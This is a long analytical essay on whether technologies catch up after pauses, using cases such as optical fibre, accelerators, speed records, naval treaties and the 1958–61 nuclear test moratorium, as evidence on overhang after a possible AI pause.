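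There was a more basic disagreement about whether the cause of a pause matters. One reader argued that overhangs are a normal part of technological development. A technology is held back until someone removes the last obstacle, and whether that obstacle is a regulation or an unsolved technical problem should make little difference. The steam engine, for example, was held back until metalworking, mathematics and physics improved. The reply was that a series of S-curves can look like a pause followed by catch-up but has a different mechanism. An S-curve is the slow, then fast, then slow improvement of a single design as it matures. The difference matters for forecasting because ending a ban does not supply a better design.

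Readers also proposed cases that Heninger had not considered, including the growth of navies after the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. He looked into the navies, decided that the available data were too unreliable, and largely kept his conclusion. The suggestion still exposed a weakness in the survey, since he had relied on his own memory for a list of bans.

The most relevant objection for AI, mentioned above from the AI Impacts blog, is that AI may be an exception because it depends on computing power. If so, Heninger could be right about most technologies and still underestimate the catch-up in AI. His point about lost demand for chips only partly answers this objection, because computing power would still improve somewhat, and the historical graphs cannot show how much of that improvement developers could turn into new capabilities.

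## Pauses caused by technical difficulty

In Heninger's survey for AI Impacts, progress in optical fibre came closest to the pattern expected after a ban is lifted, although no government had banned it. Engineers had reached the limits of one design and had to solve several problems before the next one worked. Record energies in particle accelerators showed a similar pattern.

Both kinds of pause can produce this graph because it shows only what people achieved. A ban legally stops them from using better inputs, while in an endogenous pause they lack some knowledge or equipment. In both cases, improvements can accumulate during the pause and come into use together once the obstacle is gone.

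### Optical fibre

An optical fibre carries information as pulses of light through glass. The pulses weaken and spread as they travel, so after some distance a station has to detect them and send fresh ones. Engineers measure progress by the bandwidth-distance product, which is the amount of data sent per second multiplied by the distance between stations. A fibre that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second over 100 km has a product of 100 gigabit-kilometres per second.

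In laboratory experiments from 1975 to 2000, this product doubled about once a year. The long trend consists of several S-curves, one for each generation of the technology:

| Generation | Main change | Example | Product (gigabits per second × km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Infrared light at 0.85 micrometres | 45 megabits a second over 10 km, 1980 | 0.45 |
| Second | Light at 1.3 micrometres, narrower fibre core | 1.7 gigabits a second over 50 km, 1987 | 85 |
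| Third | Light at 1.55 micrometres | 2.5 gigabits a second over about 100 km, 1990 | 250 |
| Fourth | Amplifiers, many wavelengths, control of pulse spreading | 40 gigabits a second over 1,420 km, 1994 | 56,800 |

The first three examples are commercial systems, but the fourth is a Bell Labs experiment, described in Laser Focus World's *Photonic Frontiers*, that used 16 wavelengths and 14 amplifiers. Laboratory results come earlier than comparable commercial ones, so the last step in the table looks steeper than it was.

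The third generation of fibre systems stalled partly because the glass could hardly get any clearer. At 1.55 micrometres, a good fibre loses about half its light every 15 km, which is close to the physical minimum and leaves only 1% after 100 km. By 1985, experimenters had already sent 4 gigabits a second over more than 100 km. Alferness, in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, gives 2 to 16 gigabits a second over 100-km spans as the record range for the early 1990s. The top of that range is only two doublings above the 1985 result, whereas the long-run trend would have produced at least five.

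According to Heninger, most new generations needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once. The most important for capacity was wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many streams of data through one fibre, each on its own wavelength. Engineers had proposed it earlier, but every station would have needed a separate regenerator for each wavelength, and sending a single stream faster was cheaper.

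The fibre amplifier removed this cost, because one amplifier strengthens all the wavelengths together. But unlike a regenerator, it does not reshape the pulses, so noise and spreading build up along the route. Using fibre that spreads pulses very little would create another problem, because the wavelengths then interfere strongly with one another. Li's *Terabit-per-Second Fiber Optical Communication Becomes Practical* describes the solution, which is to join fibres with opposite kinds of spreading. The pulses spread along each stretch, which limits the interference, but the spreading cancels out over the whole route.

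Growth then became very fast. By 1996, laboratories were sending a terabit (1,000 gigabits) a second, 400 times the capacity of the commercial systems of 1990. In 1999, Laser Focus World reported a record bandwidth-distance product of 2.15 million on the table's scale. By a rough calculation, that is a little over twelve doublings in the fourteen years after the 1985 result, so the technology had made up most of the growth it had missed during the stall.

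AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in this series, as one would expect if the fast growth mainly brought fibre back to its trend.

The three changes depended on each other less than Heninger's account suggests. Li counts the amplifier as one generation and wavelength-division multiplexing as the next, because the amplifier was already useful with a single wavelength. An amplifier placed in front of a detector cut the light needed from thousands of photons per bit to 39. The largest gains in capacity still depended on all three.

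### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators drive charged particles to very high speeds and make them collide. Higher-energy collisions can create heavier particles. Physicists plot progress on a Livingston chart, with a separate line for each type of machine. In *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, Tigner (1981) describes each line as climbing quickly, levelling off as builders exhaust the design, and giving way to a new line. Panofsky, who directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, observed that every technology eventually saturates.

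Heninger identified three S-curves in record collision energy, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970, and 1970 to 2010. A commenter on his survey explained that the curves have this shape because the first and last machines built with a new design add less than the ones in between. A new design may eventually raise energies by a few orders of magnitude, but builders need several machines to get the full benefit.

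The cyclotron dominated the first period. In this machine, particles circle in a magnetic field, and an alternating voltage pushes them at a fixed rhythm, once every half turn. According to EBSCO's *Physicists Develop the First Synchrocyclotron*, Hans Bethe showed in 1937 that the fixed rhythm sets a limit, because particles grow heavier as they approach the speed of light, take longer to go round, and eventually fall out of step with the voltage.

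Edwin McMillan in the United States and Vladimir Veksler in the Soviet Union independently found that slowing the rhythm of the pushes as each turn takes longer lets the particles stay in step for many more turns. *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron* reports that a machine of this kind at Berkeley first ran in November 1946 and reached a particle energy of 190 million electronvolts with at most 20,000 volts per push. Reaching that energy takes at least 9,500 pushes.

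Later machines in the second period also depended on strong focusing, an arrangement of magnets that keeps the beam narrow. Tigner wrote that the highest-energy accelerators of 1981 would have been impossible without it.

The third curve came from colliding two beams head-on instead of firing one at a stationary target. For particles of mass *m* and very high energy *E*, the available collision energy is:

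*stationary target: √(2Emc²)*

*two equal beams: 2E*

When a particle beam hits a stationary target, much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can reach a collision energy of about 14 trillion electronvolts with 7 trillion in each beam. To reach the same collision energy by hitting protons at rest, a single beam would need about 100,000 trillion electronvolts, or roughly 15,000 times as much as each LHC beam.

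How steep collider progress looks depends on which energy is plotted. Palmer, in *High Energy Colliders*, plots the energy that a single beam would need to match each machine, and finds a 33-fold rise per decade over six decades. That energy grows with the square of the collision energy, so collision energy rose only about sixfold per decade. On a logarithmic graph, a stall or a recovery therefore looks twice as large in single-beam energy as in collision energy.

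According to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018), accelerator energies rose nearly ten million times between an early cyclotron 32 cm across and the LHC, which is 9 km across. Much of the increase came from building larger machines, and technical improvement accounted for a factor of a hundred to a thousand. Builders' budgets therefore helped shape the S-curves.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) found no jump in particle energy or collision energy equal to more than ten years of progress at previous rates, so the design changes did not raise performance far above its long-run trend.

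Collision energies in particle physics have not recovered from their latest slowdown in growth. Physics Today's *Does accelerator based particle physics have a future?* describes energies rising almost 100-fold every 25 years until the pace "slowed dramatically". *High-energy Particle Colliders* (2014) also reports that progress with colliding beams had slowed considerably. In 1981 Tigner mentioned lasers as a possible basis for the next type of machine, but according to *Ultimate Colliders* (2023), the LHC, a colliding-beam machine, still held the energy record. A search for slow progress followed by rapid growth will miss such cases, because it finds only the technical pauses that people overcame.

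### When the last part is missing

Fibre and accelerators both stalled when a new design needed several parts and at least one was not ready. A simple way to represent this is to let the weakest part set the performance of the whole:

*P = min(A, B, C)*

Suppose parts A, B and C all start at 100. Over five years, A and B each gain 10 points a year and reach 150, while C stays at 100 and holds P there. If someone then finds a way to raise C to 150, P jumps from 100 to 150 and is back on its old trend. If the new version of C reaches only 130, so does P.

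In this model, better versions of A and B add nothing until C improves, whereas in the earlier model of a ban, every improvement in an input raises the possible performance. Real technologies fall somewhere between the two. The amplifier, for example, was useful even with a single wavelength.

The missing part can take decades to arrive even when the idea is already known. Researchers proposed and demonstrated amplification in specially treated glass fibre as early as 1964, according to Li, but amplifiers with enough gain for communications appeared only in the late 1980s. Tigner wrote that physicists understood the potential of colliding beams long before they had the supporting technology or knew enough about how the beams would behave.

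Progress in another field can also make a shelved method practical. In the 1980s, fibre engineers worked on coherent detection, which reads the phase of the light as well as its strength and needs as few as 9 photons per bit. Once amplifiers allowed simpler receivers to work with 39 photons per bit, the remaining gain did not justify the complex, unreliable equipment. After 2000, digital chips became good enough to take over the most difficult adjustments. They could also correct distortions from the fibre, which made coherent detection far more useful than its original purpose suggested.

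Coherent detection is closer to what people fear from an AI pause, since chips from outside the field improved for years before engineers used them for it. But the chips had other customers in the meantime. If a part has no other use, people may have little reason to improve it while they wait for the rest of the design.

### Does a technical pause create an overhang?

One reader of the AI Impacts survey thought that the cause of a pause should matter little. By this reasoning, even flying cars are in "aluminum overhang", because the metal is available but other things they need are missing. The reader accepted that a regulatory pause might make an overhang larger. Heninger said that the fibre and accelerator cases were no precedent for what AI policy might cause.

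An unused input is equally useful after a pause, whatever kept it idle. A faster chip, for example, helps as much after a technical problem is solved as after a legal ban is lifted. But growth after a pause also depends on what people learned during it, and that usually differs between technical and outside pauses.

Fibre engineers kept building systems and running experiments throughout their stall, so they gained experience and had the new design when growth resumed. A full ban on research prevents both. Another reader, who thought an overhang likely after an AI pause, described a stopped technology as one that receives very little effort. Progress then resumes in proportion to effort, but some steps must be done in order, so extra staff cannot complete them all at once. In a technical pause, people can work through many of those steps before measured progress resumes.

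The earlier model gives a rough idea of how a technical stall differs from a ban. Suppose outside inputs and own experience each normally provide half of all progress, and inputs keep growing at their old rate. After a five-year ban on all work, with nothing forgotten, 2.5 years of progress are available at once. After a five-year technical stall in which people keep learning at the normal rate, up to five years of progress may be available when the missing part arrives. The recovery of optical fibre is therefore likely to overstate the catch-up after a full ban.

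Heninger's distinction is weaker for a partial ban. If a government limited only the largest AI training runs, researchers could keep developing methods on smaller ones, much as fibre engineers kept working on parts of a system they could not yet complete. Some of those methods might become useful at large scale as soon as the limit ended. The fibre case would then be a better guide to the policy's effect, although some problems might appear only in the large runs the policy had prevented.

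### Telling the two kinds of pause apart

A stall that began before a war or a law needs another explanation. Bethe identified the cyclotron's limit in 1937, two years before war broke out in Europe. Fibre's third generation also slowed without any comparable outside event, but a later slowdown in the industry followed the collapse of the telecommunications boom in 2000. Suppliers could then offer systems that carried a terabit a second, but had no buyers for them. AI Impacts found that transatlantic capacity grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for about fifteen years, and suggested that overinvestment during the boom might explain both the growth and the stagnation.

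What people did during a pause is often better evidence of its cause than the date. If they kept spending money and publishing results but performance hardly rose, the obstacle was probably technical. Tigner reported that almost 14% of US particle physics' operating resources went to accelerator research and development, though only 1 to 1.5% went to long-range work that might produce a new type of machine. If hardly anyone was working on the technology, flat performance is weak evidence of a technical limit. Technical difficulty and lack of effort can also occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of airspeed records, where ramjet engines reach a ceiling at about 3,500 km an hour and no country had enough reason to pay for the next design.

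How a pause ended also helps identify its cause. If people resume with the old design and better inputs once a restriction is lifted, the restriction was probably the main obstacle. If growth resumes only with a new design, the pause was at least partly technical. The land speed record is hard to classify this way because both a war and a new type of engine were involved.

Accelerators in the 1940s are also a mixed case, although Heninger thought that factors internal to the technology could explain their whole pattern. Berkeley Lab's *75 Years of World-Class Science* recounts that Ernest Lawrence was promoting a giant cyclotron for 100 million electronvolts before the war. The war then diverted both equipment and people. According to the Historical Marker Project's *The Lawrence 37 Inch Cyclotron*, the magnet of a cyclotron that had led the world until 1939 was used in uranium separation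 tests in 1941–42. McMillan's *A history of the synchrotron* (1984) begins its account of the invention in the spring of 1945, when he was on leave at Los Alamos, the atomic bomb laboratory.

The US Army's bomb project later paid to convert Lawrence's unfinished giant cyclotron to the new principle, according to a history guide by the American Institute of Physics. The first beam came in November 1946, after the war had ended and the problem Bethe found in 1937 had been solved. The end of the war freed the staff and the magnets, but the old design would still have faced Bethe's limit.

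## Wars that interrupted a technology

The Second World War delayed work on large accelerators, but the old design had already reached a technical limit. In other wartime interruptions, too, it is hard to separate the effect of the war from other causes. Wars halted attempts on the land and air speed records, the contest to fly the Atlantic, and public television. In each case, engineers spent the war improving engines or electronics for military use, and the interruption later ended completely. These conditions favour catch-up growth, so if it is common, it should appear in these cases.

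The table compares the last result before each interruption with the first one after it. The final column gives the size of each discontinuity by AI Impacts' formula, in which zero means an exact return to the old trend. These sizes are rough, calculated from lists of records using the average yearly gain over the period shown.

| Measure | Last result before | First result after | Earlier rate | Size of jump |
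|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | 369 mph, August 1939 | 394 mph, September 1947 | 13.6 mph a year (1922–39) | −6 years |
| Official air speed record | 469 mph, April 1939 | 606 mph, November 1945 | 13.7 mph a year (1906–39) | +3.5 years |
| Non-stop flight distance | 1,699 km, February 1914 | 3,040 km, June 1919 | 168 km a year (1903–14) | +3 years |
| BBC television picture | 405 lines, September 1939 | 405 lines, June 1946 | No steady trend | No gain |

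### The land speed record

The British driver John Cobb set both the last land speed record before the Second World War and the first one after it. In August 1939, on the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah, he averaged 368 mph over a mile in the Railton Special, a car with two Napier Lion aircraft engines. In September 1947 he reached 394 mph in the same car, rebuilt but with the same type of engine. Another driver had set a record with a Napier Lion in 1927, so wartime advances in engines contributed little to the 1947 record. The record rose 26 mph over the eight-year gap, about as much as it had risen every two years between the wars.

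The next record came in August 1963, when the American driver Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a jet-propelled car, *Spirit of America*. By then the record was about 21 years behind the interwar trend. Over the next 27 months, jet cars raised it to 601 mph, a gain of about 85 mph a year. This was six times the interwar rate, and it cut the gap to about nine years. Progress then slowed again, and in 1983 the record was only 633 mph, about 25 years behind the interwar trend.

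Growth from 1963 to 1965 was therefore catch-up growth in the strict sense, but its apparent size depends on the baseline. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, which relies on data the group had not verified, found jumps of 12 and 13 years among the early jet cars. The step from 413 to 434 mph in October 1964 equals about 12 years of progress at the pace just before the jet cars, 1.8 mph a year, but only a year and a half at the interwar rate. The other two jumps, of 25 and 13 years, came in 1997, long after any effect of the war.

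War explains the lack of records up to 1945, and perhaps for the two years after that, but it cannot directly explain the sixteen-year gap between Cobb's 1947 record and Breedlove's first. In his survey for AI Impacts, Heninger argued that the benefit of wartime engine research arrived late. Armed forces kept the first jet engines for themselves, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

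Lack of access to jet engines probably delayed jet cars, although Cobb had an engine by 1952, when he died on Loch Ness attempting the water speed record in a jet-powered boat. Breedlove's engine came from an F-86 fighter, a type that had set an air speed record in 1948, so he did not depend on the airline market. The date when air forces began to part with old engines may therefore matter more than the date of the first successful jet airliner.

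The rules also gave car builders little reason to look for a jet engine. From 1924, the international motoring federation required the engine to turn the car's wheels, which excluded jet-propelled cars. It refused to recognise Breedlove's 1963 record for this reason, and because his car had only three wheels. The motorcycling federation certified the record instead. In December 1964 the two bodies agreed to recognise the fastest vehicle on wheels, whatever drove it.

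A better engine did little by itself to raise the land speed record. In July 1964 Donald Campbell set an official record of 403 mph in *Bluebird CN7*, which met the old rules because its 4,000-horsepower gas turbine drove the wheels. He was only 9 mph faster than Cobb had been in 1947 with prewar piston engines. Three months later, cars pushed by jets were passing 500 mph. One disappointing car cannot prove that wheel-driven cars had reached their limit, but the steep rise came from a new design as well as a better engine. The pause after 1947 was therefore partly technical.

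Tyres may have been another obstacle. For a wheel of a given size, the force pulling the tyre apart rises with the square of the speed, so it is 2.25 times as great at 600 mph as at 400. By 1964 two American tyre makers, Goodyear and Firestone, were supporting competing jet-car teams. That October, three drivers broke the land speed record five times. This suggests that the pace of the recovery depended at least as much on rivalry and sponsorship as on the length of the pause.

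Heninger also noted that little money goes into these records. Even the most expensive cars have cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and he thought someone would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more. Long stalls are normal when so few people compete, even without a world war. The record rose by only 13 mph between 1947 and 1963, and by only 33 mph between 1965 and 1983.

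An earlier stall in the same record is better evidence about the effect of improved inputs. The record rose by about 12 mph a year from 1898 until January 1906, when it reached 128 mph, and then hardly moved until 1922. The First World War explains at most part of this stall, since eight of the sixteen years came before it. After the war, drivers could use powerful aircraft engines, and the rules allowed them. One car that set the record in 1926 had a 27-litre Liberty engine, which American engineers had designed for wartime aircraft.

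The record then rose by 13.6 mph a year until 1939, close to its rate before the stall. It was nearly 16 years behind the old trend in 1922 and still about 14 years behind in 1939. Heninger also found similar growth before and after the stall, and no catch-up. Better engines may have been needed just to maintain the old rate, as each extra mile per hour became harder to gain.

### The Atlantic flight of 1919

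The American manufacturer Curtiss designed at least one aircraft to win the *Daily Mail* prize of 1913, a flying boat with enough range to cross the Atlantic. It first flew on 23 June 1914, six weeks before Britain entered the war. It might not have made the crossing, because engines of the time were weak and unreliable. The newspaper suspended the contest, but the Royal Navy adopted the flying boat, and manufacturers eventually built 478 aircraft of this family.

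The war stopped the contest, but work on the technology continued. In August 1914 a British government aircraft establishment asked Rolls-Royce for a 200-horsepower engine, and the company first ran the resulting Eagle in February 1915. By 1919 the two Eagles in John Alcock and Arthur Brown's Vickers Vimy bomber could each produce 360 horsepower. Rolls-Royce built 4,681 Eagles in all. Engine and aircraft makers therefore gained far more experience in those years than prize contests could have given them.

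Skilled people were also easy to find after the war. Alcock and Brown had both flown in it, and according to the transport geographers Bowen and Rodrigue, it left behind thousands of unemployed pilots and a large surplus of aircraft. A ban, by contrast, would tend to drive skilled people out of the field.

After the armistice of November 1918, the *Daily Mail* reopened its contest for a transatlantic flight, and several teams were ready within months. A Sopwith aircraft set out on 18 May 1919 and came down in the sea with an overheating engine. A US Navy flying boat crossed the same month, but it made several stops and took too long to qualify for the prize. Alcock and Brown landed in Ireland on 15 June, while a rival team was still testing its Handley Page bomber. So many attempts in such a short time suggest that aircraft already had the necessary range when the contest resumed.

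AI Impacts got the 351-year jump by comparing the speed of Alcock and Brown's Atlantic flight with that of ships. Flight distance is a better measure of whether aircraft returned to their own trend. In February 1914 the pilot Karl Ingold flew 1,699 km nonstop in 16 hours and 20 minutes. Alcock and Brown flew 3,040 km in slightly less time. Aircraft in 1914 could therefore stay in the air for as long as Alcock and Brown's crossing took, but at Ingold's average speed the crossing would have taken about 29 hours.

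The gain of 1,341 km equals eight years of progress at the average rate since the Wright brothers' first flights in 1903, but it took a little over five years, making it a jump of about three years. If the trend is instead a steady doubling of flight distance since 1903, the same flight was almost five years behind it. The records include few early flights, so it is unclear whether the war left aircraft ahead of their old trend or behind it. Either way, the discontinuity is far smaller than 351 years.

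Distance records then rose slowly for several years. The straight-line record of February 1925, 3,166 km, was only 4% longer than Alcock and Brown's flight, although pilots flying in circuits had covered over 4,000 km by then. A converted bomber full of fuel could break a record long before airliners could carry passengers a similar distance. The Fokker Trimotor, which Bowen and Rodrigue call the most popular airliner of the early interwar years, had a range of 1,100 km, little more than a third of the distance flown in 1919.

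### The air speed record, 1939 to 1945

In April 1939 the German pilot Fritz Wendel set an official air speed record of 469 mph in a Messerschmitt designed only for record attempts. The record stood until 7 November 1945, when a British Gloster Meteor jet reached 606 mph. A graph of official records is flat for six and a half years and then jumps by 137 mph, much like the pattern people fear after an AI pause.

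The graph shows when officials certified flights and leaves out the fastest wartime aircraft. In October 1941 a German rocket aircraft, the Me 163A, secretly reached 624 mph over the distance required for a record. This was faster than the official record of 1945, and no official record exceeded it until August 1947. If the secret flight is included, the big increase came in the first half of the war, and the return of official records brought no jump.

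The 1945 record was also about three and a half years ahead of the old trend. In the earlier model, progress can overshoot the trend after an outside pause only if an input sped up or another source of progress appeared. The jet engine is the obvious candidate for the cause. Engineers had worked on the Meteor's engines since 1936, began developing the aircraft in 1940, and first flew it in March 1943. Jet aircraft might well have appeared without the war, but military funding and urgency probably brought them sooner.

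Piston-engined propeller aircraft were probably close to their limit in 1939. The speed record had risen by only 29 mph in the previous four and a half years, and no other piston-engined aircraft beat Wendel's speed until 1969. Measured against this slower pace, the 1945 jump is about 15 years. The change of engine can therefore explain a steep rise even without a pause, as the change of design did for cars.

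AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers only official records and fits a straight line to most of the period. It shows no jump of more than ten years in 1945. Its only jump of that size, 19 years, came in 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. Official records then rose by 129 mph a year until 1965, compared with 16 mph a year before the jump. No war had interrupted the records in those years, although Cold War rivalry gave governments a strong reason to pay for faster aircraft.

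The speed record for passenger flights across the Atlantic was far above its old trend in 1945. AI Impacts gives record speeds of 174 knots in 1938 and 288 knots in 1945. The record had been rising by about 3.6 knots a year since 1919, so the gain of 114 knots equals about 32 years of progress in seven years, which put the record about 25 years ahead of the trend. But few people were trying to cross the ocean as fast as possible in those years, and the earlier trend is based on very few flights, so the jump is weak evidence of how much faster aircraft technology itself advanced.

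The First World War left a similar gap in official air speed records, but this time growth was faster afterwards. The record stood at 127 mph in September 1913 and 171 mph in February 1920. It then rose by about 26 mph a year to reach 267 mph in November 1923, compared with a rise of 15 mph a year from 1906 to 1913. The record was about three years behind that earlier trend in 1920 and less than a year behind it by 1923.

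How much the air speed record caught up depends on where the trend starts. Measured this way, it looks like an almost complete return to trend, and a clearer example of catch-up than the land speed record. But official records rose by about 23 mph a year from 1910 to 1913, and on that trend the air speed record was four years behind in both 1920 and 1923, so it had made up almost none of the delay. Aircraft development had also continued throughout the war, and an unofficial flight in 1919 had already reached 191 mph.

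### Television

Television already had regular viewers when the war began. The BBC shut down its service on 1 September 1939. Engineers made great advances in electronics during the war, largely because of radar, which uses many of the same kinds of parts as television. But when the BBC reopened the service on 7 June 1946, it used the same 405-line standard as before.

The line count is a poor measure of what the engineers could have done. A broadcaster and its viewers' sets must use the same standard. Keeping 405 lines let the BBC restart with existing equipment and let people use the sets they had bought before the war. Britain's first service with more lines began in 1964, and 405-line broadcasts continued until 1985. A technology may therefore have a large overhang and still restart where it stopped, because its users and operators want to keep what they already own.

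The United States adopted a 525-line standard for commercial television in 1941, a few months before it entered the Second World War. The government stopped the manufacture of sets in 1942, though a few stations stayed on the air. American broadcasters kept the 525-line standard after the war but gained better cameras. During the war, the electronics company RCA had developed the image orthicon, a very sensitive camera tube, partly for guided weapons. Stations began using it in 1946, and it let them shoot with much less light.

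Sales of American television sets then grew quickly, even after the regulator froze new station licences in 1948. This is hard to call catch-up growth, because commercial television had barely started before the war and had no established trend to return to. Much of the growth could have been the ordinary early rise of a new product. The camera tube is more direct evidence that military research can improve an input while the civilian product is on hold, but it doesn't establish how much faster television developed as a result.

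### What war stopped and what it sped up

Records can pause while work on the technology continues, so it helps to check whether anyone was still building it. Aircraft makers built more than ever in both wars, and only contests and official record attempts stopped. Work on record-breaking cars and on BBC television stopped or nearly stopped, but neither showed a prompt jump when it resumed. Cobb returned with his 1939 car and the BBC with its 1939 standard, although better engines and electronics existed by then.

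Using old equipment is the quickest way to restart, and it needs no new designs, staff or suppliers. People may use the better inputs only when they replace that equipment, so the first result after a pause can understate the overhang. For the land speed record, full use of the better engines took another sixteen years, for reasons that had little to do with the war.

All the cases in which performance ran ahead of an old trend come from aviation, where people kept gaining experience and governments paid for better engines. A peacetime ban would normally provide neither the experience nor the funding. War also changes what people want to build, and it can lead to a new design, such as the jet aircraft, that waiting alone would not have produced.

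A ban on civilian AI that allowed secret military work would be closer to the wartime pattern. Published results could stay flat while capabilities kept rising, just as the air speed record stayed flat from 1939 to 1945 while aircraft got faster. Published results would jump when the ban ended, even though work had continued throughout.

The slow return of the land speed record may still be a poor guide to AI. Few people were trying to break it, the reward was mostly prestige, and the rules discouraged the new engines. AI developers would have large potential markets and could have strong financial reasons to use better chips at once. The Atlantic contest shows how quickly several teams can act when the equipment is ready, trained people are available and a prize is on offer. All three were in place seven months after the armistice.

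## Treaties, moratoria and bans that ended

Treaties and bans are a closer parallel to a planned pause in AI than wars are, because governments adopt them on purpose, while a war interrupts civilian technology as a side effect. The cases below differ in what people could still work on during the limit, and in whether it ended on a single day, gradually or hardly at all.

### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

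In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the leading naval powers stop building battleships for ten years. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty the following February. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the treaty limited replacement battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and a second treaty in 1930 extended the pause in building by five years.

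The powers had been about to build much larger ships. Japan planned four fast battleships, known only as Numbers 13 to 16, for completion by 1927. Britain planned four battlecruisers bigger than any battleship then afloat. The table compares the Japanese design with ships that navies completed before, during and after the holiday. The tonnages are approximate because navies measured them with different amounts of fuel on board.

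| Ship | Status | Displacement (long tons) | Main guns | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hood* (Britain) | Completed 1920 | 42,000 | Eight 15-inch | 32 knots |
| Number 13 (Japan) | Cancelled, due by 1927 | 46,700 | Eight 18-inch | 30 knots |
| *Nelson* (Britain) | Built to the treaty limit, 1927 | 34,000 | Nine 16-inch | 23 knots |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | Completed 1941 | 64,000 | Nine 18-inch | 27 knots |
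| *Iowa* (United States) | Completed 1943 | 48,000 | Nine 16-inch | 33 knots |

Designers knew by 1921 how to draw a ship of nearly 50,000 tons, although nobody had yet made the gun planned for Number 13. *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, had guns of the same calibre as those planned for Number 13 and was slower.

Inputs such as boilers did improve during the pause. Number 13 was designed with 22 boilers to produce 150,000 horsepower, while *Yamato* produced the same power with 12, and *Iowa* produced 212,000 horsepower with eight. But ship size did not return to its old trend. From *Dreadnought* in 1906 to *Hood* in 1920, the largest battleships and battlecruisers grew by about 1,800 tons a year. *Yamato* entered service more than 21 years after *Hood* and was 22,000 tons larger, which is about 12 years of growth at the earlier rate. By this rough measure, it was nine years behind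 the trend.

The old trend in ship size might not have lasted even without a treaty. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, the US Congress disliked the cost of further expansion, and the war had left Britain nearly bankrupt. If building would have slowed anyway, *Yamato* was less than nine years behind where ship size would have been without the treaty.

The treaty still left warship designers plenty of work. Britain could build two new battleships, and every navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection to each old one. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished hulls into large aircraft carriers. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the agreement did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the powers soon competed to build the largest cruisers it allowed.

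The skills and plant specific to battleships suffered more. According to Naval Gazing, the long holiday did terrible damage to Britain's private battleship builders. Admiral David Beatty, a British delegate, had foreseen the problem and argued for building slowly instead of stopping. When Britain rearmed, its mills could not roll enough heavy armour, and in 1938 the navy ordered about 12,000 tons of it from Czechoslovakia.

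The limits on battleships broke down at different times for different navies. Italy laid down battleships of more than 40,000 tons in the mid-1930s and declared them as 35,000. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty, which expired two years later. Britain, France and the United States then kept a size limit under a new treaty and raised it to 45,000 tons in 1938. The first American battleships after the building pause were 35,000-ton designs because their designers had worked to the old limit.

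### The dispute over fleet tonnage

A reader of Heninger's survey for AI Impacts thought the number of ships was better evidence of catch-up than their size. The US Navy entered the Second World War with seven full-sized aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. Counting each escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized carrier, the reader calculated that the carrier force grew from 7.3 to 61.2 by 1945, more than eightfold. The fleet's total tonnage rose from just under 2 million to over 11 million between 1940 and 1945. Naval aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, so each new carrier was also far more useful than one built in 1922.

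Heninger then found a series for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. It appeared to show an overhang for the United States between the wars and perhaps for Italy, but for none of the other great powers. After discussing the series with Bean, who writes Naval Gazing under that pseudonym, he concluded that it was unsuitable because it mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with those in reserve, and was wrong by a factor of ten in places. He found no series for the period accurate to within even a factor of two.

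His other objection would apply even with perfect data. An industrial country that feels threatened spends a larger share of its income on ships and its fleet grows, so tonnage mostly reflects budgets. Bean made the same point about the carriers. The United States built so many because it was at war with Japan, and without the treaties or the war it would not have had more than thirty full-sized carriers in 1945.

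Better aircraft had raised the value of each carrier, and a country that resumes building with better inputs gets more for its money. But we can't tell from an eightfold rise in a wartime fleet how much of the growth came from those inputs. The rise is also weak evidence of the effects of delay, because the treaties had allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers, and it had not used the whole allowance when they lapsed.

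Countries tend to leave arms treaties when they expect to need the arms, so building surges when the limit ends, whether or not the treaty created an overhang of held-back progress. A surge after a treaty is therefore weak evidence of such an overhang. The pattern does suggest that if rivals abandoned a pause out of fear of each other, they would all then spend heavily.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

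The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union held its last test before the pause on 3 November and resumed testing on 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. No agreement then limited testing by either side until the treaty of 1963, which banned tests everywhere except underground.

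Tests were the only way to learn how a new design behaved. In 1958 an American working group, whose paper the US State Department has since published, expected the country to have tested designs in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of the year. It also thought that further tests could greatly improve the yields of many later missile warheads. The moratorium therefore blocked progress that the group believed was still possible.

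Design work continued without the tests. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American weapons laboratories, acquired much faster computers, and Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments with nuclear yields too small to count as explosions. Engineers also turned designs they had already tested into finished weapons. Livermore complained in 1959 that this work and the uncertainty about future tests were holding back its more advanced ideas. Time's *The Atom* describes the moratorium as frustrating for specialists who did not know whether their country would ever need their knowledge again.

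The burst of Soviet tests that followed was larger than everything the country had done before.

| Period | Soviet tests | Total yield (megatons) | Largest test (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–57 | 50 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| 1958 | 36 | 16.3 | 2.9 |
| 1959–60 | None | – | – |
| 1961–62 | 140 | 229 | 50 |

In 16 months the Soviet Union released more than eight times the explosive energy of all its earlier tests together. The 140 tests it carried out in that time average 35 a year when spread over 1959 to 1962, almost exactly the 1958 rate. The Soviet programme therefore carried out about as many tests as it would have at a steady pace, but concentrated them at the end of the period.

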